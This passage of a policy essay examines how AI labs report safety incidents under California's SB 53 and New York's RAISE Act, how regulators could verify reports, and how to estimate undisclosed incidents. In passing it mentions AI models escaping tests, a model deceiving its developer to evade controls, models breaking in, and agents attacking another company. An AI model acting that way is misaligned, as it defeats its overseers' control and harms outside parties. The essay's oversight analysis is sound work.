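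But companies write their own securities filings and choose what to include with investors in mind. Theft of the model weights would clearly matter to investors, but a model that misbehaved inside the company and harmed nobody might not. Filings also list many things that could go wrong, so a warning that models might escape from tests doesn't show whether any have. Google and Meta are so large that even a serious failure in their AI work may seem unimportant to their investors. A lab that has never sold shares to the public may file nothing comparable.

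### Duties to report incidents

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. But SB 53 allows only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

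California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine them up to the same amount for a first violation. Both states set the revenue threshold at $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The bad publicity would probably hurt a lab more than the fine, but only if the public found out.

What a lab has to report matters more than how quickly it has to report it. In California, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. Losing control of a model has to meet a similar test, but it also counts if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so lawyers could argue about whether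 OpenAI had to report it. The 2023 theft from OpenAI's internal forum would almost certainly not have counted.

The 15 days also start only when the company discovers the incident, and Anthropic made that discovery about three months after its models' first break-in. A lab that monitors its models badly will discover and report fewer incidents, so a low count could reflect either good safety or poor monitoring.

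Outsiders won't see the individual reports. California exempts both these reports and the confidential summaries of internal use from public records requests. It will publish only anonymised incident totals each year. If the state announced 30 incidents, readers couldn't tell whether one lab had 25 of them or several labs had a few each.

### How California could check what labs report

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, a 2025 paper by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The lawsuit against OpenAI fits this criticism, since the investigation began after a very public attack.

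*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, is more favourable. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence about a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still needs stronger ways to evaluate AI systems and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also consider the level of detail in safety frameworks an important choice.

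Several people who worked on the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports. This shows how few experts there are to write, follow and enforce the rules, though it doesn't discredit these people's work on the report.

California already has some ways to check what labs disclose. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office that labs report to, so if a hacked company reports an attack and the lab responsible doesn't, officials can ask why. Officials can also compare the labs' reports with what employees tell the attorney general. When a lab redacts a document that the law requires it to publish, it must keep the full version for five years, so a later investigator could see what it left out.

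The state may soon get more information from labs. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published two days after the lawsuit, recommends wider incident reporting, independent verification throughout training, development and deployment, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. These are recommendations so far, but California has already passed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. If the state published even a short verdict on each lab's reports, outsiders would learn far more than they can from an annual total.

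### Allowing for uneven exposure

Employees are more likely to leak dramatic failures than routine ones. An employee may risk a job to reveal that a lab's AI agents attacked another company, but probably not to reveal that a review of who can copy the weights is three months late. Leaks can therefore show that a lab failed badly in some area, but they are a poor guide to its ordinary work. As with a lab's own statements, evaluators should give specific claims more credit than vague ones. They should also ask whether the source was in a position to know, since a safety researcher may know exactly how a model behaved but very little about why the board approved its release.

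Open labs may also look worse than closed ones. Suppose one lab has 20 incidents and the public learns of 80 percent of them, while another has 40 and the public learns of 20 percent. The public would know of 16 incidents at the first lab and only 8 at the second, even though the second had more.

If evaluators knew what share of incidents became public, they could correct for this. They can sometimes estimate that share by comparing two separate lists, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a lab discloses 20 incidents, and former employees and victims independently describe 10, of which 5 are on the lab's list. The lab has disclosed half of the incidents that others found. If it disclosed the same share of all its incidents, the total is about 40. This estimate is probably too low, because dramatic incidents are likely to appear on both lists while minor ones appear on neither.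 Both lists also have to use the same definition of an incident.

For most labs, nobody has a second list. Evaluators can still avoid treating a lab as worse just because someone investigated it. The more than 80 incidents at OpenAI are a reason to ask Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other labs how often they have lost control of an agent during testing, how they define losing control, and how they would have noticed. Until a lab answers, evaluators shouldn't assume its number is lower than OpenAI's.
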